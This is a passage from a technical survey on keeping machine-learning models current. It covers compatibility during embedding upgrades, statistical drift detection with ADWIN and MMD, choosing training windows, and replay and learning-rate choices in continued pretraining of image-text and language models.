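This method scored 71.3%, 59.7% and 69.7% in the three upgrades with the old index unchanged, about nine or ten points above the old systems. Some of this gain probably comes from fine-tuning on captions similar to the test captions. After re-encoding and the last round of fine-tuning, the scores were within one point of those for new encoders trained together without a compatibility requirement. Training also took 15% to 34% fewer GPU-hours.

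A new encoder that is compatible with the old index can still give poor results while the index contains both old and new vectors. In the upgrade from CLIP to Qwen 2B, an earlier compatibility method, BT², scored 61.3% on the old index but only 13.8% after a tenth of the images had been re-encoded. One version's similarity scores can be systematically higher, which pushes relevant images from the other version down the list. Wang and colleagues corrected this by using labelled examples to convert each version's scores to a common scale, which raised BT²'s score to 61.4% without changing the embeddings. Their own method needed the same correction in that upgrade, and its lowest score rose from 36.6% to 59.0%. They tested only single upgrades, so it is unknown whether the method would still work over a series of them.

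## Can drift be detected from embeddings?

Drift can be detected from embeddings if it changes the inputs in a way the embeddings reflect and there are enough recent data. A statistical test can compare recent embeddings with older ones without labels. The test cannot detect drift that changes only the correct labels, and it doesn't show whether a change in the inputs harms the classifier. Detectors that track the classifier's errors measure that harm directly, but they need correct labels, which often arrive late or never.

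### Detecting drift from errors

Khan and Sadaoui distinguish learner-based detectors, which monitor a classifier's performance, from distribution-based detectors, which compare data from two periods. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), introduced in 2007, is a well-known learner-based detector. For each prediction, it records a 1 if the classifier was wrong and a 0 if it was right, and adds the result to a window of recent results. It then tries different ways of splitting this window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It signals drift if the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

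ε = √[ ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ],  where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The constant δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. The window keeps growing as long as no split exceeds its threshold. After an alarm, ADWIN discards the oldest results.

The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. Khan and Sadaoui call m the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but the inequality justifies only half that value, which is what the formula above uses.

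Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time over 900 predictions, and then its error rate rises to 30%. With δ = 0.05, ADWIN's threshold after 100 more predictions is 0.25, so the rise of 0.20 does not trigger an alarm. After about 170, the threshold drops below 0.20 and ADWIN signals drift. A rise from 10% to 15% would not trigger an alarm however many new results arrived, because 900 old results are too few to establish the earlier error rate precisely enough.

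Late labels add to this delay. *What Changed?* (2026) tested a detector that monitors both the inputs and their relation to the labels. The detector took 1,300 samples to detect a changed relation when labels arrived on time, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late. Late labels did not affect how it detected changes in the inputs, since that needs no labels.

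### Comparing two windows of embeddings

A distribution-based detector tests whether two sets of embeddings could plausibly come from the same distribution. Comparing only their averages would miss a change in how widely they scatter. A common alternative is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within each set with similarities between the sets. In the version that *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses,

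MMD² = average k within the recent set + average k within the reference set − 2 × average k between the sets

Here k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / (2σ²)) is the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The averages within a set exclude each embedding's similarity to itself. A common choice for σ² is the median squared distance between embeddings in the combined data.

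Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but single numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the reference embeddings are 0 and 1 and the recent ones are 2 and 3. The median squared distance is 2.5. The similarity is 0.82 within each set and averages 0.47 between them, so MMD² is 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.70.

This value means little by itself because it depends on σ and the size of the sets. For comparison, a permutation test mixes the two sets, splits them again at random and recalculates MMD². These four numbers can be split into pairs in only three ways, and the other two give −0.28 and −0.41. The observed split has the highest value, but this would happen by chance one time in three. With four embeddings in each set there are 35 possible splits, so the observed split would have the highest value by chance less than 3% of the time.

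*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses MMD to compare a sliding window of recent embeddings with a fixed reference set. It sets the alarm threshold from 1,000 random splits of the reference embeddings. It also uses a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check for changes in the distribution of the classifier's scores. MMD can detect a change in the embeddings even if the distribution of scores stays the same.

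Detection depends partly on how many embeddings are tested together. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the other collections. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 embeddings generally detected the shift more often as the window grew. Methods that judged each image separately reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77. A small shift shared by many images can be clear in a group even when it is hard to distinguish from normal variation in a single image. The study tested shifts between collections, not shifts over time.

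False alarms can be a bigger problem than missed drift. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (Wan, Liang and Yoon, 2024) tested MMD on streams with known drift points, using raw data rather than pre-trained embeddings. Only 32% of MMD's alarms were correct on an artificial stream with sudden changes. On readings from insect sensors, 38% were correct when the temperature changed suddenly and 8% when it changed gradually and repeatedly. Some of the false alarms may be repeat detections of the same change, because a sliding window still contains old data for a while afterward.

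Their own detector trains a small encoder as the stream arrives, so that samples from the same short period get similar embeddings and samples from distant periods get different ones. On the same three streams, 100%, 55% and 26% of its alarms were correct.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms when nothing has changed. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 18 a year.

### What an unlabelled test cannot detect

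As with the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, a change in P(Y|X) alone does not change the distribution of embeddings, so neither more unlabelled data nor a better test would help detect it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this in two domains and found that when only P(Y|X) changed, all of its label-free indicators stayed identical in every window.

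Detectors that work without labels therefore assume, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes, that inputs and their relation to the labels often change together. Both changed in the clinic example, where illness A became rarer and the share of patients with a rash fell from 45% to 33%. A statistical test could detect that fall given enough patients.

But such an alarm does not show what caused it. Suppose instead that both illnesses remained equally common but caused fewer rashes, so that A caused a rash in 44% of cases and B in 22%. The share of patients with a rash would again be 33%, but the probability that a patient with a rash has A would still be 0.67, instead of falling to 0.18. The old diagnostic rule would be as reliable as before, whereas the other change would make it wrong most of the time.

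Drift can also go undetected because the encoder discards the feature that changes. In the plant-disease example, green and yellow leaves get the same embedding, so no test on the embeddings can detect that yellow leaves have become common, even though the classifier makes more mistakes as the disease spreads. In terms of the embeddings, the change in the inputs is a change in P(Y|f(X)) alone. Checking the average colour of the photographs would have detected it, which is a reason to monitor some properties of the raw data as well.

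A small random sample of labelled data can reveal both kinds of failure. With 200 labels, an accuracy estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would be easy to detect.

### Which shifts remain visible in time-series embeddings?

Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, measured how much information embeddings retain about a shift as it gets smaller. They generated artificial series of 128 values, in which each value depended partly on the one before. Some series were stable. In others, the mean or the variance changed halfway through, or the values followed a steady trend.

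The researchers embedded each series with three pre-trained models, Chronos2, MOMENT and TOTEM, and trained a linear classifier to identify which of the four types each series was. For comparison, they trained similar classifiers on simple statistics such as the mean and standard deviation. One of these also used measures of change over time, such as the slope. The table gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the four types. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

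| Input to the classifier | Full-size shift | 25% of full size | 12% of full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos2 embeddings | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| MOMENT embeddings | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| TOTEM embeddings | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Simple statistics | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Simple statistics and changes over time | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

At full size, the mean moved by about 3 to 8 standard deviations of the series, and simple statistics identified the shifts better than any of the embeddings did. At 12% of that size, the mean moved by 0.3 to 1 standard deviation, and TOTEM's score was close to guessing. The shifts became gradually harder to detect as they got smaller.

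Choi and colleagues conclude that pre-trained embeddings retain weak shifts that the simple statistics miss. Chronos2 has a clear advantage at 25%, but at 12% it scores only 0.01 more than the fuller set of statistics. MOMENT is no better than that set at either size.

The models also lost different information. Chronos2 and MOMENT retained even weak changes in variance, while TOTEM's embeddings often made a series with a shifted mean look stable. A detector that used TOTEM could therefore miss a change visible in a plot of the raw values. At full size, all the types, including trends, formed distinct groups in a plot of Chronos2's embeddings.

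Longer series made weak shifts easier to identify. For shifts at 12% of full size, Chronos2's score rose from 0.35 with 64 values to 0.64 with 512.

Another experiment varied how strongly each value depended on the previous one. Beyond a certain point, such a series no longer returns to its mean, and classical statistics treats it as a different kind of series. The embeddings changed smoothly as the dependence passed this point, so they provide no natural threshold for an alarm.

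These scores come from classifiers trained on labelled examples of each shift. An unlabelled test such as MMD doesn't use such examples, so it might miss a shift that the classifier detects. A low score also doesn't prove that an embedding has lost the information, because a nonlinear classifier might still find it.

### Alarms about harmless changes

If all embeddings move at right angles to the direction a linear classifier uses, MMD can detect a large change even though every score stays the same. With enough data, MMD can also detect changes too small to matter. Since the average embedding of web text moved almost every year, a sensitive enough test on that text would signal drift almost all the time.

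Some newer detectors therefore look only for harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's expected loss has risen too far above its original level, while limiting the probability of a false alarm.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to detect harm without new labels. Their method, CALD, works with models for tabular data that receive labelled examples as part of their input. It briefly trains the last part of such a model to predict the correct labels in a small reference set while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new data.

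If the new data resemble the reference set, these aims conflict, and the loss on the reference set stays high. If the new data are unfamiliar, the model can change its predictions on them with little effect on the reference set, so the loss is lower. CALD repeats the procedure on K batches of familiar data to learn which losses are normal, and signals drift if the loss on a new batch is unusually low. At a 5% significance level with K = 99, the probability of a false alarm on familiar data is at most 6%.

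In tests on 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. The theoretical support is weaker. The proof that the loss will be lower covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. The limit on false alarms also doesn't apply to their main comparison, because they used data with known shifts to choose the learning rates. Since CALD uses no new labels, it cannot detect a shift that changes only P(Y|X).

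### Does the answer depend on the choice of windows?

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning it has no well-defined answer that anyone can check. A detector compares samples collected over two periods, not the distributions at two moments, so its result depends on where each period begins and ends.

They illustrate this with data whose standard deviation is always 1 and whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If a detector splits the data in the middle, the means of the two halves differ by about 5, half the difference between the start and the end. Each half also has a standard deviation of about 1.75, because it mixes data with different means. A split near the end gives a good estimate of the current distribution but a poor one of the starting distribution. Nobody can tell which split is right without knowing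 how the data arose.

Real data streams rarely come with a record of when drift occurred, so researchers often judge a detector by whether it improves a classifier's accuracy. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the alarms were correct. A detector that often signals drift makes the classifier retrain often on recent data, which can improve accuracy even if the distribution hasn't changed.

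They compared 22 methods on 11 streams of tabular data, including electricity prices, weather records and insect sensor readings. Four detectors, one of them in two versions, reset a classifier after each alarm. The classifiers were naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. D3 trains a second classifier to tell old data from new and signals drift if that classifier succeeds. The table gives median ranks over the 11 streams, where 1 is best, and shows only the better version of D3.

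| When the classifier starts again | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 13 |
| At fixed intervals | 12 | 13 |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 16 | 12 |
| After a DDM alarm | 14 | 9 |
| After an IBDD alarm | 10 | 11 |
| After a D3 alarm | 9 | 9 |

Methods that combine many decision trees did much better. Adaptive Random Forest, which uses drift detectors to replace trees, had a median rank of 2. Aggregated Mondrian Forest, which doesn't use drift detectors, had a rank of 3, as did an ordinary random forest retrained at fixed intervals on all the data so far. A random forest retrained only on recent data had a rank of 4.

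The two online forests could learn from each new item immediately, but the ordinary ones had to wait for the next retraining. When all four followed the same schedule, an ordinary forest was the most accurate on every stream. The one trained on all the data was best on eight streams, and the one trained on recent data on three.

These results show that the type of classifier can matter more than drift detection, but detectors may still help. Resetting a classifier after D3's alarms was more accurate than resetting the same classifier at fixed intervals on 7 of 11 streams for naive Bayes and 8 of 11 for the Hoeffding tree. The fixed interval was only 60 items for most streams, so a better schedule might have reduced this advantage.

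Khan and Sadaoui's evaluation of 15 detectors, published four months later, does not answer the objection. They used six artificial streams with known drift points, but measured the accuracy of the retrained classifiers rather than whether the alarms came at the right time. They also included no classifier without drift handling. With a Hoeffding tree, the six window-based detectors each averaged 0.60 or 0.61 AUC on sudden drift, while Adaptive Random Forest averaged 0.94. This agrees with Gower-Winter's finding that the classifier matters more than the detector.

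Their results on real data are also doubtful, because FTDD and KSWIN, two detectors that use different statistical tests, have identical scores on both real streams with both classifiers. This may be an error in the tables.

A better reply is that detection has purposes other than deciding when to retrain. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish monitoring a changing environment from adapting a model to it, and argue that a model's loss is generally unsuitable for monitoring. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) makes the related point that a model can minimise its loss without identifying when the data changed. By this reasoning, the success of scheduled retraining is weak evidence of how well a detector can warn people of a change. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept part of this. They object to the purpose detection has been given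 rather than to detection itself, and say researchers should try to find out where and how data change as well as when.

For a pre-trained encoder, a natural choice for one of the two windows is the data on which the team last checked the classifier. A detector can then test whether today's embeddings differ from the embeddings of that data.

Using a fixed reference also makes slow drift easier to detect. Suppose one coordinate of the embeddings has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean rises by 0.001 with each item. The means of neighbouring windows of 100 items differ by 0.1 on average, less than the standard error of 0.14, so comparing them will usually not reveal the drift. After 1,000 items, the current window's mean differs from the first window's by 1, about seven standard errors. This comparison shows that the data have moved since the last check, but not when they began to move.

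## Can continued training with old data replace retraining from scratch?

Continued training can often replace retraining from scratch if the developers still have the old data and need an up-to-date model regularly. In large experiments on dated web data, models that kept training on a mixture of old and new data roughly matched models retrained from scratch every year or two, with 2.5 to 2.7 times less computation. Models that kept training on new data alone did clearly worse on older material. But on fast-changing subjects such as programming, models usually did better without the old data.

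### How far back should the training data go?

More examples reduce the error that comes from chance, but older examples describe a distribution that has since changed. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the usual form of this trade-off. If a classifier learns from the r most recent samples, its error beyond that of the best available classifier is roughly

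√(d/r) + rΔ

The number d measures how complex the classifier can be. For a linear classifier, it equals the number of adjustable weights. Δ is the most the distribution can change from one sample to the next. The statistical error, √(d/r), shrinks as r grows, while the drift error, rΔ, increases.

Adding one more old sample lowers the statistical error by about √d / (2r^1.5) and raises the drift error by Δ. The best r makes these equal:

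r = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

With d = 1,000 and Δ = 0.000001, the best r is about 63,000. The statistical error is then 0.126 and the drift error 0.063, for a total of 0.19. If drift is eight times faster, the best r falls by three quarters to about 15,700, and the total error doubles to 0.38.

A moderate mistake in r raises the error only slightly. In the original example, using twice or half the best number of samples raises the error from 0.19 to between 0.21 and 0.22. Using ten times the best number raises it to 0.67, and using a tenth raises it to 0.40.

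The formula omits constant factors, so these figures can be compared with each other but are not actual error rates. It also assumes that the samples are independent, training weights them equally, and the distribution keeps moving away from its starting point at the full rate Δ. Real drift may pause, reverse or affect only a few classes. The formula is almost uninformative for deep networks. If d were 86 million, the number of weights in a ViT-B, the lowest possible value would be 8.3, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. A pre-trained network also doesn't start from scratch, so it may need far fewer recent samples than the formula suggests.

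In practice, nobody knows Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal give an algorithm that doesn't need to estimate it. The algorithm starts from the latest sample and keeps doubling the window. At each step, it looks for the function, such as the error of one particular classifier, whose average differs most between the current window and one twice as long. If chance could explain the difference, the algorithm accepts the longer window; otherwise it stops. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. Finding the function with the largest difference is feasible for some simple models, such as linear regression, but would be very hard for a deep network. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses a similar method to estimate how common each category is, which is what changes in label shift.

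### When old patterns return

A window discards data by age alone, which is a mistake if an earlier pattern comes back, as holiday shopping does. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a simple case in which a program tracks one noisy number, such as the demand on a cloud service. Over T steps, the number's average jumps S times among M recurring levels.

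If the program starts over after every jump, its total error grows in proportion to √(ST). If it could recognise each returning level and reuse all the earlier data from that level, the total would grow only as √(MT). With 100 jumps among four levels, that is a fivefold difference.

However, the program detects a jump only after a delay and may miss a short one, so some stored data belong to the wrong level. Reusing more data reduces noise but also repeats these mistakes. In the paper's illustration, the error is lowest with an intermediate amount of reuse.

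Gafni and colleagues propose an algorithm that reuses a stored block only if the block's average is statistically compatible with recent data, and that caps each block's total influence. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm matches ideal reuse as long as there are at most about √T jumps in T steps, or 1,000 jumps in a million steps. They also prove that no algorithm can match ideal reuse this closely when jumps are much more frequent.

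The theorem concerns a single number and doesn't carry over to an encoder. It still gives a reason to select old data by their similarity to current data as well as by age, and to limit how often training repeats them.

### How much new data is enough?

After an abrupt change, the old data may be useless, and new data is scarce at first. Retraining immediately risks overfitting to a few unusual samples, while waiting leaves an outdated model in use. A detector such as ADWIN signals the change but doesn't indicate when there is enough new data to retrain.

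*When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes CALIPER, a test for time series that uses only the data that arrived after the alarm and doesn't train the real model. For each new observation, a small regression predicts the value from earlier transitions from one state to the next. It weights each transition by exp(−θz), where z is the distance between its starting state and the current one. At θ = 0 all transitions count equally, and at a high θ only those with starting states most similar to the current one matter.

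If similar states lead to similar next states, and the data contain enough of them, concentrating on close matches should improve the prediction. CALIPER therefore runs the regression at several values of θ and adds up the errors for each. It recommends retraining once the total error never rises as θ increases. It also requires a minimum number of close matches, which depends on how many variables the series has.

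The researchers tested CALIPER on four groups of datasets, including motion capture and car data, with three types of model and two drift detectors. They report that it matched or outperformed using the best fixed amount of new data. Its assumptions limit it to abrupt drift in data that follow a rule from one moment to the next. Unrelated photographs follow no such rule, so a team updating an image encoder would need another test, such as accuracy on a small labelled sample of recent data.

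### Yearly updates of an image-text model

TiC-CLIP, which measured how OpenAI's CLIP aged, also tested ways to keep such a model current. Garg and colleagues gave each method timestamped web data in seven yearly steps, from 2016 to 2022, with earlier data included in the first step. Each year, most methods continued training the previous year's model with the same computing budget, C. The baseline was a new model trained from scratch each year on all data so far, with a budget that started at C and grew by C each year to reach 7C.

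The table shows results in percent for the second-largest of their web datasets. ImageNet accuracy is for the final model, without any labelled training examples. The last three columns show how often the yearly models matched images and captions correctly, on average.

| Training each year | Total compute | ImageNet | Pairs from earlier years | Same year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
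| New data only | 1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| New data and a fixed amount of old data | 1 | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| All data so far | 1 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| All data so far, longer training | 1.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Retraining from scratch | 4 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Replaying old data during continued training greatly improved performance on earlier years and on ImageNet, but barely changed it on later years. Replay therefore helps a model keep what it has learned but doesn't slow its decline on newer data.

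The paper gives two main figures for the compute saved by continued training, 2.5× and 2.7×. If continued training uses C of compute at each yearly step, it uses TC over T steps. Retraining uses C + 2C + … + TC, which is (T + 1)/2 times as much. Two smaller collections, from Flickr and Reddit, had four steps each, so the ratio is 2.5. On these collections, continued training on all the data performed about as well as retraining.

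Over the seven steps of the web data, retraining from scratch took 4 times as much compute as continued training, but the continued model's ImageNet accuracy was 4.7 points lower. Training the continued model about 1.5 times as long nearly closed that gap and reduced the compute ratio to 2.7.

Continued training saves compute only if a new model is needed every year. The last retraining alone uses 7C, the same compute as all seven updates combined at the standard budget, so a team that needed a model only in 2022 would save no compute by updating one every year.

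Most of the benefit of continued training comes from the starting weights. On the Flickr collection, models trained on all the data with the same yearly compute budget reached 29.3% on ImageNet if they started from the previous model (a warm start), and only 5.2% if they started from random weights. The models that started from random weights had too little compute to catch up, so this doesn't contradict Ash and Adams's finding that a warm start can harm the final result. In a test closer to theirs, with ImageNet arriving in eight random parts and much longer training, the warm start lowered the result by 0.9 points.

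Having some old data mattered more than which old data was kept. Garg and colleagues compared keeping a random half of the old image-caption pairs with keeping the half that matched best or the half that matched worst. ImageNet accuracy with either of these halves differed by less than 0.2 points from accuracy with the random half.

### Eleven years of web text, one month at a time

Seven steps are few for a model that a company might update every month. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a much longer sequence of 114 Common Crawl releases, from May 2013 to July 2024. It reports over 150 experiments, mostly on language models with 3 billion parameters. Each model trained first on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then on further tokens split equally among the next 113 releases, for a total of 220 or 440 billion.

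For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart. Each model trained on equal amounts of text from every month up to its cutoff. Together they used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the longer continued training runs.

The table shows excess loss for the 440-billion-token runs. As in the study by Thomas and colleagues, excess loss measures how much worse a model predicts text than a reference model does. The reference here is the model retrained in July 2024, and a negative value means the tested model did better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an excess loss of 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher.

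| Training each month | Older months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new data, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half and half, with a falling peak learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replaying old data, the models forgot much of the older text. Using old data for half of the training mix prevented nearly all of this forgetting. Drawing equal amounts from every month prevented slightly more but included too little new data. By July 2024, only one token in 114 came from the current month. Garg and colleagues had recommended equal shares, but over seven years rather than 114 months.

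Replaying even a little old data helped. In the 220-billion-token runs, using 10% old data cut the excess loss on older months from 0.072 to 0.039 and raised it on the current month only from 0.027 to 0.029. With 50% old data, the excess loss was 0.024 on older months and 0.042 on the current month. Increasing the share to 90% barely reduced the excess loss on older months, to 0.022, and raised it on the current month to 0.066.

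The claim that continued training matches retraining needs a qualification, because the continued model had used 440 billion tokens by the time it was compared with the last retrained model, which used 220 billion. Continued training used fewer tokens in total only because the alternative was to retrain seven models. A continued run that also used 220 billion tokens did worse on older months, with an excess loss of 0.024 compared with −0.003 for the retrained series.

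### Where old data help and where they hurt

The best amount of replay depends on how quickly a subject changes. Li and colleagues also tested the 440-billion-token models on accepted answers from two question-and-answer sites, successive versions of the documentation for two programming libraries, and names in changed and unchanged Wikipedia passages. The table gives the excess loss on material from about the same date as the model.

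| Test | New data only | Half old data | Equal amounts from every month | Retraining every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Changed Wikipedia passages | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
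| Unchanged Wikipedia passages | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.030 |

PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, came out in 2016, so pages from before then contain nothing about it. Each one replayed takes the place of a newer page that might mention it. NumPy, a library for numerical computing, is older and appears most in the early crawls. Crawls from before February 2016 were also the most useful for mathematics questions.

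Replaying old data can even make a model worse on old material. On programming questions older than the model, the excess loss was 0.017 without replay and 0.027 when half the training data was old. The models apparently learned more about those questions from newer pages than from pages written at the time.

When tested on Wikipedia facts from a given month, models often did best years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay. Later crawls probably repeat those facts. Some of what a model forgets about old crawls may therefore be their formatting and mix of subjects, which matter less to most users than facts do.

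Developers cannot train a single model with a different mixture for every subject unless they can sort the training data by subject. Of the fixed mixtures, Li and colleagues recommend one with about half old data, or slightly less, because it avoids a poor result on any one test.

### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. It normally rises at the start of training, called warming up, and then falls almost to zero. At that low rate a model learns little from new data, so continued training has to raise the rate again, or re-warm it. A higher peak helps the model learn new material but overwrites more of what it learned before.

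The best peak learning rate for an update depends on the size of the update. Garg and colleagues updated an image-text model yearly, with each update as long as the first phase of training, and got the best results by returning to the original peak each time. Li and colleagues used monthly updates that were only 1% to 3% as long as the first phase, and got the best results on current text with a peak 30 times lower than the original.

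In the 440-billion-token runs without replay, lowering the peak learning rate slightly each month reduced the excess loss on older months from 0.082 to 0.058 but raised it on the current month from −0.011 to −0.002.

Short trials can lead developers to choose too high a learning rate. Over the first ten months, peak learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 gave the same excess loss on older text, 0.002. Over all the months, the excess loss was 0.072 with the higher peak and 0.062 with the lower one.

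The gradual rise in learning rate is not always necessary. The yearly image-text models reached 57.3% accuracy on same-year pairs when each update started at the peak rate, compared with 53.0% when the rate rose gradually. The largest models, however, needed a short warm-up to keep training stable. Practice still varies, and *FIRE* (2026) describes a two-phase language-model run in which the rate returns to its original peak over the first 10% of the second phase.

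Another option is to hold the learning rate constant and lower it only when a model is needed. The next update then continues from the weights saved before the rate was lowered, so it needs no re-warming. In TiC-CLIP's smaller experiments, this schedule improved both continued and retrained models but didn't narrow the gap between them. The sudden rises in loss caused by re-warming may therefore do little lasting harm.

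### Penalties and averaged weights

Developers who cannot keep old data can try to preserve what the model has already learned. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to weights that matter for older data, much like MAS, the penalty that Hu and colleagues tested on image encoders. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalises differences between the new model's outputs and the previous model's.

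Neither EWC nor LwF was a substitute for replay on web text. In the 440-billion-token runs, EWC reduced the excess loss on older months from 0.082 to 0.055 but raised it on the current month from −0.011 to 0.011. Lowering the peak learning rate each month protected the older text almost as well, did less harm on the current month, and required no extra computation. LwF changed almost nothing, and strengthening its penalty made the model worse on every measure. EWC and LwF each took about 30% more computing time in the researchers' implementation.

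Garg and colleagues write that LwF improved image-text models' matching on earlier years by 7% on their medium-sized web dataset, but their results table gives 25.6% with LwF and 25.7% without it.

Averaging checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, also requires no old training data. After each update, the developers combine the previous average mₜ₋₁ with the newly trained weights wₜ:

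mₜ = (1 − β) mₜ₋₁ + β wₜ

This weighted average of the old and new weights resembles the formula for a momentum teacher, but here developers apply it once per model update and continue training from the result. Suppose a model has a single weight w, with loss w² on old data and (w − 1)² on new data. Training only on new data moves the weight from 0 to 1, which raises the old loss from 0 to 1. Averaging the two weights gives 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 on both datasets. A neural network's loss is not a simple curve like this, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a poor one.

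In TiC-CLIP, averaging raised accuracy on earlier years from 52.6% to 55.2% and lowered it on the same year from 58.4% to 57.5%. Training with a fixed amount of old data raised accuracy on earlier years to 60.9%, so averaging achieved about a third of that gain. The researchers chose β by testing on earlier years, so the method still needs a small amount of old data for evaluation.

Li and colleagues tested a related method, an optimiser called Schedule-Free that averages weights during training. It reduced the excess loss on older months from 0.082 to 0.063, again a much smaller reduction than replay achieved.

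### Updates that contain their own replay

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, give a more optimistic account of training on new data alone. They updated six open language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages crawled after each model's original data ended, then tested them with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on daily news.

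Average performance improved on questions about events both before and after the original cutoff. The average over thirteen standard tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value for every model. The researchers explain this by noting that 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new crawls had also appeared in earlier ones. A new crawl therefore repeats much of the old web without anyone having to store it.

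A model can forget a good deal even when its average score is stable. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model had a net gain of 16.7 points on true-or-false questions about older events: it corrected 26.0% of its answers but got 9.3% newly wrong. Some of these changes could be lucky or unlucky guesses.

The results for the two kinds of question also suggest that not all of the improvement comes from new knowledge. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 4.1 points for events after the cutoff and 0.5 for earlier events, as expected if the models had learned recent news. But on true-or-false questions, accuracy rose by 4.6 points for later events and 5.4 for earlier ones. Five of the six models also improved on questions from pages published after their new training data ended. They may have learned useful background or become better at answering this kind of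 question.

These results conflict less with TiC-LM's than they first appear to. TiC-LM's monthly crawls also contained repeated pages, and its models retained Wikipedia facts fairly well without replay. TiC-LM found severe forgetting when it measured how well models predict whole pages from up to eleven years earlier. Öncel and colleagues tested factual knowledge after a single update and did not compare the updated models with retrained ones.

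They also found that, for such updates, six billion tokens of carefully selected text worked as well as 40 billion tokens of a broader selection, and performance levelled off within the first third of training. The best learning rate for new facts differed about tenfold from the best one for preserving general ability. Models with more original training per parameter tended to gain less from the update, which could be a sign of lost plasticity. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from six models in three families that differ in many other ways.

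### Data that must go and facts that should

Replay requires storage and permission to keep the old data, and training on everything so far becomes more demanding each year. In the image-text experiments, replay with a fixed-size store came within about two points of full replay while using 3.5 times less data by the seventh year.

Expiry policies require some data to be deleted, even if a replay method would otherwise reuse it. Continued training still starts from weights that the deleted data helped to shape. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data removes that influence, so continued training may not be enough if the data was deleted to make a model forget someone's records.

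If storage is limited, a varied sample is better than a repetitive one. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compared two stores of biographies with a similar number of tokens. Keeping one biography of every person led to noticeably less forgetting than keeping two biographies of half the people. Replay can also be timed, and *When to Review* (2026) schedules old text for when the model is about to forget it, using SuperMemo-2, an algorithm designed for human learners.

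Replay also preserves outdated facts. Suppose a country gets a new prime minister in the last of the 114 months, and each month's pages mention that month's prime minister equally often. If half of the last month's training data is old, at least half of the mentions are of a former prime minister. If the data comes equally from every month, over 99% are. Dates and context in the text may help a model tell former prime ministers from the current one, and Li and colleagues suggest adding timestamps to documents or filtering the replayed data.

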